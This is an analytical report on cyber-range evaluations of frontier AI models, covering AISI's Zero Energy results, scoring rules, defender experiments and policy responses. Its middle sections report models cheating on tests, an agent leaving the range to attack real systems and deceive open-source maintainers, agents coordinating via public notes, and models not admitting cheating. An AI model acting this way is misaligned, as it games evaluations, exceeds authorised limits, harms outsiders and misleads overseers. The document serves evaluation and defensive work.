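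The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. News reports led with this run, although it took only about a third of the median time. The fastest time is relevant because an attacker who needs just one success could start many runs at once and stop them all when the first one finishes. But the attacker would have to pay for every run. At the median run's rate of about $11 an hour, 12 parallel runs would have cost nearly $700 by the time the fastest one finished.

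A typical attacker running one agent should expect to pay closer to the median. No finished run failed, so the median is also a fair guide to the cost per success. The average could be somewhat higher if a few runs were very long.

Some reports contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would measure how long human experts took on the same range, with the same starting point and objective, and how often they succeeded.

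The five months spent building the range matter to AISI because if models immediately solve new ranges that take that long to build, the institute will struggle to keep a test that is too hard for the best models. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of AI cyber ability this year.

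### Agents that ran experiments

When the Astra models encountered a well-protected service, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and combined what they learned from different systems, according to the technical report that Zorz quotes. They also built their own tools or repaired existing ones. AISI says it had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

In the bakery, an agent that knows only standard methods would try each one on the kitchen computer and give up if none worked. An agent that experiments might guess why the computer is rejecting it, test the guess by changing one thing, and drop the guess if the response stays the same. Several such tests could lead it to a method it didn't know when it started.

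The behaviour is evidence that the agents did more than recall a solution. Nobody had published a route through Zero Energy, and AISI kept internet access off throughout the tests. The agents could still use what they had learned in training about the kinds of software on the network.

It is harder to say how new the ability is. The Last Ones has common weaknesses and a planted route, so an agent can finish it with known methods and has little reason to experiment. Zero Energy probably brought out an ability that earlier ranges didn't require, and the models have probably improved too. Since Sol faced the same network, comparing its logs with the Astra models' logs would help show how much came from the models. The Astra models' advantage would look like better judgement if Sol also experimented but chose poor experiments, or like a new way of working if Sol only repeated standard methods.

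### How hardened was the network?

AISI lists many limits on its results. These limits affect two claims differently: that these models can take over a hardened network by themselves, and that the Astra models are much better at this than Sol.

Removing the safeguards doesn't weaken either claim, because both are about what the models can do and AISI removed them from all three. The released product is more restricted than the version AISI tested. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

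The lack of human or AI responders matters much more for the claim about hardened networks. Zero Energy has endpoint protection, a limited form of active defence that The Last Ones didn't have, but no security team was watching for an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra almost two days, so a team would have had time to notice them. The models' experiments on well-protected services would probably also have caused errors and failed requests that a team could see. AISI says the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

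All three models had the same advantage here, so their ranking on this range is still valid. The ranking might change on a monitored network, where a slow attacker is exposed for longer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look equally reliable on Zero Energy, but a security team would have had nearly three times as long to catch GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive data, including login secrets, from the rest of the system. These protections didn't work well on the range, whose virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. Turning them off weakens the claim about hardened networks, because a careful company could have them on. How much depends on whether the agents' routes would have run into them. AISI could find out by repeating some runs on physical machines with the protections on.

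The range's systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent could therefore have used a flaw that the software's makers had already fixed, which made the network easier to attack than a current one. GPT-6 Astra, at least, would have had to find any flaw made public that autumn by itself rather than recall it, because its training data ended by June and it had no internet access.

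It is unclear whether the lack of cloud services made the range easier or harder to attack than a real company. Most companies rely on outside providers for logins, storage and security tools, and AISI calls a network without any of these "unusual today". Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an intruder less to search, but it has no real users to deceive or neglected old systems to exploit. The results therefore can't be applied directly to a typical company, which might be harder to attack or considerably easier.

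The most awkward problem is a configuration error in the range's router, the device that directs traffic between its parts. The agents were meant to reach the protected internal services only after taking over some outward-facing machines, but the error let them reach those services from their starting machine. They still had no logins, though AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

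Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside, but better evidence about what they can do once inside, since they still had to get from no login to full control of the research domain.

The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, because it was in the network that all of them attacked. But the agents had to notice the opening and use it. If the Astra models did this and Sol did not, Sol in effect faced a harder range, and some of the gap would reflect that single discovery. A list of which runs used the opening would show whether this happened.

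Other limits mean the results may understate what the models can do. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the agent might improve the results, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description for this network, but the same models might do worse on networks with a security team, current updates and a correctly configured router.

### Zero Energy and the Critical rating

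AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra was mostly about zero-days. Zero Energy is relevant to OpenAI's other condition for the rating, which is that a model can carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

The agents received only a goal, and they carried out the attack from their starting machine to the final objective. Their experiments are good evidence that at least part of their approach was new. "Hardened" is the most difficult part of the definition to apply. OpenAI's lower level, High, refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, which might better describe a network with some protections turned off, old updates and no one monitoring it.

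Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but the two findings are compatible. Most challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber involve a single device or program. A company network connects many products, so an intruder can sometimes get through by combining small weaknesses even if every product is fairly secure. Neither OpenAI's definition nor AISI's result establishes how many protections a network needs to count as hardened.

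### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the results. In it, Peter Haigh argues that the progress of the strongest models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

The results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, according to the passages that KBY Technologies quotes. But the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It is most worried about organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also expects defenders could detect such attacks, though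 detection helps only if someone is watching and can respond in time.

Its advice to technical teams has three parts:

1. Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install security updates on the rest within hours, and monitor them continuously.
2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can update, scan or monitor.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with better logins, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

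The NCSC's top priority concerns the stage of an attack that the router error left least tested in Zero Energy. The advice is still sensible, because the Astra models' success suggests that internal services may not withstand an attacker who can reach them.

Real attacks also support an emphasis on basic protections. A week before the Zero Energy results, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers used agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the agents worked faster and on a larger scale than people could. Zero Energy shows that the strongest models can also make progress where the familiar weaknesses are missing, but attackers don't need that ability against organisations that still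 have those weaknesses.

The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Even with a lag of seven months, roughly what AISI found for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive in April 2027. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so AISI's tests without safeguards would then show what ordinary users could do.

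### Separate tests from outside and inside

In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start the agent outside the network in one set of runs, so that it has to break in, and with a foothold inside in the other. This would fix the problem caused by the router error and show which part of an attack is difficult for a model, which the single score for Cooling Tower could not. A model that succeeded in 10 of 10 runs from inside but only 2 of 10 from outside would be a serious danger to a company whose network an intruder had already entered, but much less of a danger to one with a well-protected network edge.

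AISI also intends to test the strongest models from other developers. Until it does, nobody can compare the Astra models with Claude or Gemini on this range.

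## When agents break the rules or leave the range

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy without internet access. Until the summer of 2026, it had normally given agents open internet access on its ranges so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It changed its approach after some agents used the internet to target people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

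Such behaviour is a safety problem, and it also affects what a score means. If an agent reaches the objective without intruding, full completion does not show that it can carry out an intrusion. In the bakery, for example, an agent could find the code word in the grading software, and the automatic grader would record the same success as for an intrusion.

### Every model tried to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) examines how often models try to cheat. It defines cheating as an action, forbidden by the rules or outside the task's scope, that the agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. An action can meet this definition even if the model did not intend to deceive.

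AISI tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on CTF challenges, according to CyberScoop. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Mythos Preview did so in 7.8 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Those rates correspond to 67 and 37 runs.

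The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used another language model to read the logs and flag these attempts. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

The rates measure attempts, so they don't show how many scores would have been wrong. They also come from isolated tasks, while a range gives an agent many more chances to break a rule in each run.

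AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. This makes models harder to compare, because if reviewers miss the same share of cheats for every model, the one that tries to cheat more often gets more undeserved credit, even if it is no better at hacking.

AISI has people review the logs behind its published capability results to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. The review is a useful safeguard, but it cannot rule out cheating that the reviewers missed.

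### Nineteen actions outside the range

Four days after publishing the analysis, AISI began comparing a new range with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
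|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

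OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. But nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI still classed Sol's two actions as unauthorised because they involved real outside accounts and services and were not necessary to finish the range.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. Agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfiguration explains only part of the problem.

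The misconfiguration that put some of Irregular's CTF tests online was a separate problem, which Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July. In one test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

### The runs affected one another

The table suggests that Mythos 5 acted outside the range in 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in 3 per cent. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the runs were not independent.

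One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them. Sol's one affected run also involved access details that another developer's agent had left in public.

Evaluators reset a range after each run so that every agent gets a fresh start, but they can't reset what agents leave on the internet. A later agent in the July tests could therefore have started with help that an earlier one did not have. If Mythos 5 had not been in the comparison, Sol might have taken no unauthorised actions. The nine Mythos 5 runs may also reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the range, since AISI traces most of the behaviour to one sustained line of activity.

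An agent could also distort success rates by solving a range and posting its notes where later agents can find them. Ten successes in ten runs might then mean that one agent worked out the intrusion and nine followed its notes. Evaluators can test for this by checking whether success becomes more common in later runs, but if agents run in parallel, they would also need to know which agent found what, and when.

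### A cheat, a surprise or a broken range

Agents often reach an objective in ways that the builders did not intend, and not all of these should count against them. A useful test is whether the route would exist outside the evaluation.

An agent that gets the flag by probing the evaluation software has cheated, because a real company's network contains no grader with the answer in it. Looking for the answers elsewhere is also cheating. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI's models apparently did this in July, when they targeted Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, during an OpenAI benchmark.

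GPT-5.2-Codex's unplanned path through one of OpenAI's range scenarios looks more legitimate. Real networks also have paths that their designers overlooked, so OpenAI was right to count the scenario as passed if the path stayed inside the simulated network. Partial credit is harder to assign. In the bakery, an agent might skip the fifth milestone, controlling the kitchen computer, and still reach the owner's machine. It would have the recipe after completing only seven of the eight milestones, so evaluators need to decide in advance whether getting the recipe earns credit for all eight.

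A broken range doesn't test what its builders think it tests. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber task so that no agent could solve it. The model being tested kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. The model's score of zero on that task can't be used to judge its hacking ability, though its behaviour is some evidence of how it responds when it is stuck. A fault can also make a range easier, as Zero Energy's router error did.

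The July actions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Real attackers use outside services and deceive people, so a test of maximum capability should arguably give credit for both. But AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and no evaluator can let an agent deceive a real maintainer to test whether the deception works. To measure how well agents deceive people, AISI needs simulated people inside the range, like the employees in some of Irregular's scenarios. Until it adds them, a range score leaves out part of what an unrestrained agent might do.

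### Counting the affected runs

After reviewers find a cheat, they have to decide what to do with the run. In the ten bakery runs, the agent reached the recipe in runs 2, 4, 7 and 10. Suppose an audit shows that the agent took the code word from the grading software in run 7, the fastest, and that in run 10 it tried the same thing, failed, and then crossed the network as intended.

| Rule | Success rate |
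|---|---|
| Count every code word | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Count run 7 as a failure | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Leave run 7 out | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Count runs 7 and 10 as failures | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Leave runs 7 and 10 out | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Counting run 7 as a failure and run 10 as a success seems the best way to measure ability, provided the failed cheat gave the agent nothing useful. Leaving run 7 out assumes that the agent would otherwise have succeeded about as often as it did in the other runs. That is probably too generous, since agents may be more likely to cheat when they are stuck. But the agent might have crossed the network properly if it had not found an easier way, so 30 per cent could be too low. Evaluators could report 30 and 40 per cent as limits and say how many runs were affected.

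AISI doesn't say in its cheating analysis whether it counts a run with a successful cheat as a failure or excludes it. With only ten runs on a range, this choice can move the result by several percentage points.

Evaluators need a different rule for faults. They can repeat a run that an unrelated fault cut short, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. If a prompt made the range look impossible, as in some of the July runs, they should not pool the results with those from correctly configured runs, whether the agent succeeded or failed.

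The scoring rule also determines how much an undetected cheat distorts the result. A model passes one of OpenAI's range scenarios if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs. If a model could never solve a scenario properly but got away with cheating in 2 per cent of its runs, it would have a 28 per cent chance of passing. Its average success rate would be too high by only about two percentage points.

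### Why evaluators can't just ask the model

AISI asked models whether they had cheated, which would be much easier than reviewing their logs, and found that they did not reliably admit it. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, sometimes perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning was not enough to detect cheating either. They often cheated without mentioning it, and some wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions AISI classed as cheating, because it controls how much it writes at each step.

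AISI also had trouble working out whether the agents in July knew that their targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

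Evaluators therefore can't excuse an action just because the agent wrote that everything was simulated. For scoring, it is safer to classify a run by what the agent did and record its explanation separately.

Affected runs are also hard to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber test and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026 that it didn't find until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

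### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October it had resumed most testing, after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. These changes make the tests safer but also change what the scores measure.

Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and staff now have to justify using it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By late August, AI developers and security firms were also debating whether to run cyber tests online at all, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

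Without the internet, an agent can't download a missing tool or look up how an unfamiliar program works. A real attacker can do both, so offline scores may understate what a model could do. Working offline evidently didn't stop the strongest models, since every finished Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded. But it may partly explain why the Astra models built and repaired their own tools, since agents on earlier ranges could usually download them.

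The change also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. If a new model finishes The Last Ones offline in 7 of 10 runs, as Sol did in AISI's published results, it could still be more capable than Sol, because it may have had less help. AISI could measure the effect by running Sol again under the new rules. Ten more runs would probably be cheap, but they would reveal only a large effect.

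Offline tests run at different times should be easier to compare, because the internet changes and somebody may publish a solution between two tests of the same range. AISI could recover some realism by giving every agent the same stored collection of tools and manuals. It says it is building detailed network controls into its ranges to preserve realism while limiting what agents can reach.

Real-time monitoring can also affect scores. AISI's monitors are meant to flag or block actions outside the scope, but if one blocks a legitimate action, the agent may fail because of the monitor. AISI would need to report how often the monitors intervened and whether those runs continued.

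As part of its review of test design, AISI checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This should prevent another impossible task, but AISI can't do it for Zero Energy, which has no intended route. AISI also thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, so agents may be most likely to cheat on the ranges that are hard enough to test the strongest models.

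Clearer instructions would help, but evaluators can't depend on them. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit agents' permissions and rehearse emergency shutdowns.

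## How the range designs differ and how closely they match real networks

Internet access is only one of the design choices that affect a range score. The table compares the main ranges on the others.

| Range | Size | Starting access | Planted route | Defences | Objective | Budget per run | Runs per model | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | 15 small networks | foothold on one machine (retailer scenario) | yes | almost none | differs by scenario | unpublished | 16 per scenario | no |
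| Carnegie Mellon networks | 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines | attacker's own machine | yes | none | data, or control of certain machines | 75 minutes | 5 per network | yes |
| The Last Ones | about 20 machines | network connection, no login | yes | none | control of the network | up to 100 million tokens | usually 10 | no |
| Cooling Tower | office network and industrial system | inside the office network | yes | none | industrial control system | up to 100 million tokens | usually 10 | no |
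| CyScenarioBench | 10 or 11 scenarios | undisclosed | yes, sometimes several | some monitoring tools | undisclosed | 1,000 turns (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | undisclosed | no |
| Zero Energy | three domains | network connection, no login | no | automatic endpoint protection, no security team | control of the research domain | median of 73 million tokens used (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 12 for each Astra model | no |

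### Credit for partial progress

A planted route lets evaluators give credit for each step along it, but they have to assume that a good agent will follow that route. Counting the machines an agent controls avoids this assumption. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used this measure on two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armies and governments.

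Their results show why a machine count can mislead. On one network, Claude Opus 4.6 won control of the main domain in three runs, taking 11 of 13 machines in two of them and only 6 in the other. A machine count puts that run far behind, even though all three reached the same objective. On the other network, the agent scored 16 out of 15 because it also took over machines that weren't on the builders' list. In the bakery, an agent that took over every office machine that leads nowhere could outscore one that went straight to the kitchen.

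According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, the firm's scenarios use attack routes that its experts have followed in real clients' networks. This makes the weaknesses realistic, but ranges built this way probably underrepresent companies that kept the experts out.

### Private and public ranges

Builders keep most ranges private so that models can't find the solutions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a team of Opus 4.6 agents on a commercial training network with 27 flags. The agents captured 19, but they had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14. Blocking internet access stops agents from looking up solutions, but a model may still remember one from training. Even on a private range, a model may recognise a well-known flaw, and Irregular notes that success on tasks built around known flaws can mix reasoning with recall.

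When a range is private, outsiders cannot repeat the test or check it for mistakes. They know about the router error in Zero Energy only because AISI reported it. Tests that depend on a commercial platform can also become impossible to repeat. Hack The Box, which runs the training network with 27 flags, closed another service that researchers had used for attack-and-defence tests, so nobody can now reproduce those results.

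Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to MHBench, the platform for the Carnegie Mellon networks, and measured the effect. They could do this because MHBench is open source, and they could not have done it with The Last Ones.

If builders generated layouts by algorithm, as the Carnegie Mellon team does, they could publish the program but keep the test networks secret. Outsiders could then check the design, and a model could not memorise the layout, although it might still learn which kinds of weakness to expect. AISI could also publish The Last Ones once it is too easy to be useful.

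### How long would a person take?

A step in one range may be much harder than a step in another, so AISI also rates difficulty by how long a human expert would need. With enough tasks rated this way, it can calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in expert time, that the model can complete at a given success rate.

Isolated tasks are becoming too short to measure models on this scale. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Ranges are long enough to extend the scale, but the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, not a measured time. A secondhand online summary, *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, gives 14 hours for what seems to be the same 32-step range, so AISI may have revised its figure.

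Estimates like this can easily be too low, because they add up the time for each step of the route but leave out the time that someone who doesn't know the route will spend in the wrong places. If each of the bakery's eight steps takes half an hour, the estimate is four hours, but a real intruder might lose a whole day on the stock-keeping machine.

Timing real people would help, but some will give up. Suppose six of ten experts finish a range in an average of 20 hours and the other four quit after 40 hours. Calling it a 20-hour range would leave out the people who found it hardest, so evaluators would need to report the failures too.

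In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared people and agents on isolated tasks. They reused CTF challenges from an earlier study in which novices and technically skilled people had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. The participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later used Sonnet and Opus 4.6 to solve every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

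That difference can't be used to calibrate a scale of expert hours, because most participants were not experts and many never finished. The comparison also shares a flaw with ranges, because one model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

### Quiet networks

Real networks are full of old files, unused accounts and machines that have nothing to do with an intruder's goal. Ranges have much less of this clutter. Even in the Fudan ranges, which include many irrelevant machines, more than a quarter of all machines lie on a relevant attack path. In a company with thousands of machines, the share would probably be tiny, and an agent could use most of its budget searching.

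Clutter can also help an intruder, because defenders have to pick the attack out of it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. A range with a defender but no ordinary staff activity would make those few alerts far too easy to spot.

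Most ranges have no defender. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed poor coverage of monitoring as a weakness of CTF challenges and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. More than a year later, AISI still tested Claude Mythos Preview on ranges without them. Cost may be part of the reason. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders, but warn that such tests are much more expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

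As a simpler first step, evaluators could install ordinary monitoring software, let the agent continue even after it triggers alerts, and report how many runs reached the objective before the first serious alert. This would distinguish a quiet success from one that set off hundreds of alerts, though it wouldn't show whether a security team would have stopped the agent.

### What active defence did to success rates

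Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the most direct published test of active defence. They had Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without an AI defender, which was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller security model. Runs lasted an hour on the two MHBench networks and had no fixed time limit on the two commercial ones.

| Network | Defender | Without defence | With defence |
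|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 machines | covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Commercial enterprise network | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 6 of 13 in 12 hours |
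| Commercial enterprise network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 11 of 13 in 5 hours |
| Commercial military network | either model | 16 machines in about 48 hours | none in 5 to 7 hours |

Defenders stopped the attack on MHBench when they covered every machine, but barely slowed it on the larger network when they covered only one. The researchers summarise this as a fall in attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent, which doesn't match their own table. A defender on a single machine left the attacker with 60 to 70 per cent of the flags, and alias2-mini made no difference on the enterprise network, where it eventually locked itself out.

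Some of those victories would be disastrous for a real company. On the 30-machine network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable, which would have locked out staff as well as the attacker. In the bakery, a defender could protect the recipe by disconnecting every computer, but nobody could then take orders. A fair test needs to measure whether the business can still operate.

The defended and undefended runs on the military network differ too much in length for a direct comparison, even though this network looks like the clearest success for defence. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only 3 of the 15 machines, so 3 against 0 is a fairer comparison than 16 against 0. When alias2-mini was defending, it never detected the attacker. Protections already in place, such as strong passwords, kept the attacker out.

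Other features of the set-up could bias the results in either direction. The defenders had administrator access, and on the commercial networks they also had a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think they probably overestimated how well the defenders detect attacks. The tables show only one defended run for each combination of network, defender and placement. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, so an independent replication would be valuable.

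In a follow-up with more runs, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers ran 20 experiments against AI defenders, ten on an enterprise network and ten on a military one. Opus 4.6 broke through in all ten enterprise runs and in none of the military ones, whichever model was defending. The network apparently mattered more than the defender, but there were no undefended runs for comparison. Each experiment lasted about six hours. The researchers argue that more time would not have helped because the attackers on the military network had no new approaches left to try. A longer defended run would test that claim better, since an attacker facing no defender had needed about 48 hours over several sessions on what seems to be the same network.

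Commercial security software can also make later runs harder than earlier ones. Prinos and Brush, of the security company Horizon3.ai, ran its automated attack tool in an eight-machine lab protected by a Microsoft product. Alerts from earlier runs had built up, so the product treated the machines as high risk and cut off later attacks almost immediately. Several runs in a row produced hardly any data. The researchers now clear the alerts between runs, which makes the test fairer but less like a real company, where an intruder's failed first attempt may make the second harder.

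These results show that a score from an undefended range can be far too high for a defended network. The effect ranged from nothing to complete prevention, so the results can't be used to work out how much to lower other scores. They also come from Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra might cope much better with a defender, or might lose more of its advantage if it succeeds partly by trying many things.

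### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Defence works largely by making attacks more expensive, and AI may make them cheaper. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, based Google DeepMind's approach on this idea. They argue that the main danger is a steep fall in the cost of the stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. Their framework has four stages:

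1. Choose a set of typical attacks. The team selected seven types, including phishing and malware, after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for human attackers, from incident records and expert cost ratings.
3. Test whether AI makes those stages cheaper by measuring time, success rate, the expertise still required and how easily the attack scales to more targets.
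4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the cost of attacks.

Suppose a human intruder in the bakery needs one hour to map the office, ten hours to take control of the kitchen computer and one hour for everything else. An AI that halves the mapping time cuts the total from 12 hours to 11.5, while one that halves the time for the kitchen computer cuts it to 7. A step count would give an agent the same credit for either step, even though halving the time for the kitchen computer saves the attacker ten times as much time.

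The framework also exposes a gap in the ranges. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected skills such as avoiding detection and keeping access. An AI that made it much easier to avoid detection would score no higher for it on The Last Ones, where nobody monitors the network. Skill at gaining first access would not raise scores on AISI's early ranges either, because they skip that step.

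But the team's own test falls short of the framework. It used 50 private CTF challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and the published results are mainly the share that the model solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model limited to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11. A solve rate doesn't show how much time or money an attacker would save. To estimate that, evaluators also need to know how much time and money the stage takes without AI, which again raises the problem of unmeasured human times.

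Evaluators could use ranges to answer part of this question by recording the time and tokens an agent spends on each stage and timing experts on the same stages. The comparison would show where AI saves the most effort and whether any one stage still takes a lot of it. If one does, reducing the effort for every other stage helps an attacker only a little.

### From ranges to real systems

Ranges help judge risk only if models that do well on them also do well on real networks. In May, AISI said its evidence did not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

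AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from July 2026, describes a two-week search for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud research platform. The models worked on a separate staging copy with no real users or data, and started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five separate steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

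This is good evidence that the ability to combine steps carries over from ranges to real systems, because nobody had planted the weakness, but it doesn't show that the model could have broken in from outside. AISI doesn't name the model or say how many attempts failed, so nobody can compare the result with a range score or calculate a success rate. The £150 excludes staff time, which was considerable for some methods. Both an autonomous agent and a researcher working with a model found the weakness, and AISI doesn't say which did it for £150.

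The exercise also tested detection, since the staging copy had the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions, while a more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour. A range that doesn't penalise noisy behaviour may therefore be fairly realistic for a company with basic monitoring, but much less so for one with better tools and staff who respond to alerts.

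A government project gives a reason to doubt that range rankings carry over to other security work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine public bodies used AI to scan their published code and produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, though some were already known and under control. Many of the best and nearly best models performed about equally when tasks were well designed. A large lead on a range may therefore mean little for finding flaws in code, although the project only searched for weaknesses and did not carry out intrusions.

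Attacks by criminals and states provide evidence that no authorised test can. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it.

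Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. That same month, it reported that no Claude model with ordinary tools had obtained an asset on five of nine Carnegie Mellon ranges, and it had treated those failures as a sign of limited risk. The two findings are compatible because the attackers had built their own scaffold and made the key decisions themselves. A model can therefore fail ranges by itself and still do most of the work in a real intrusion when people direct it.

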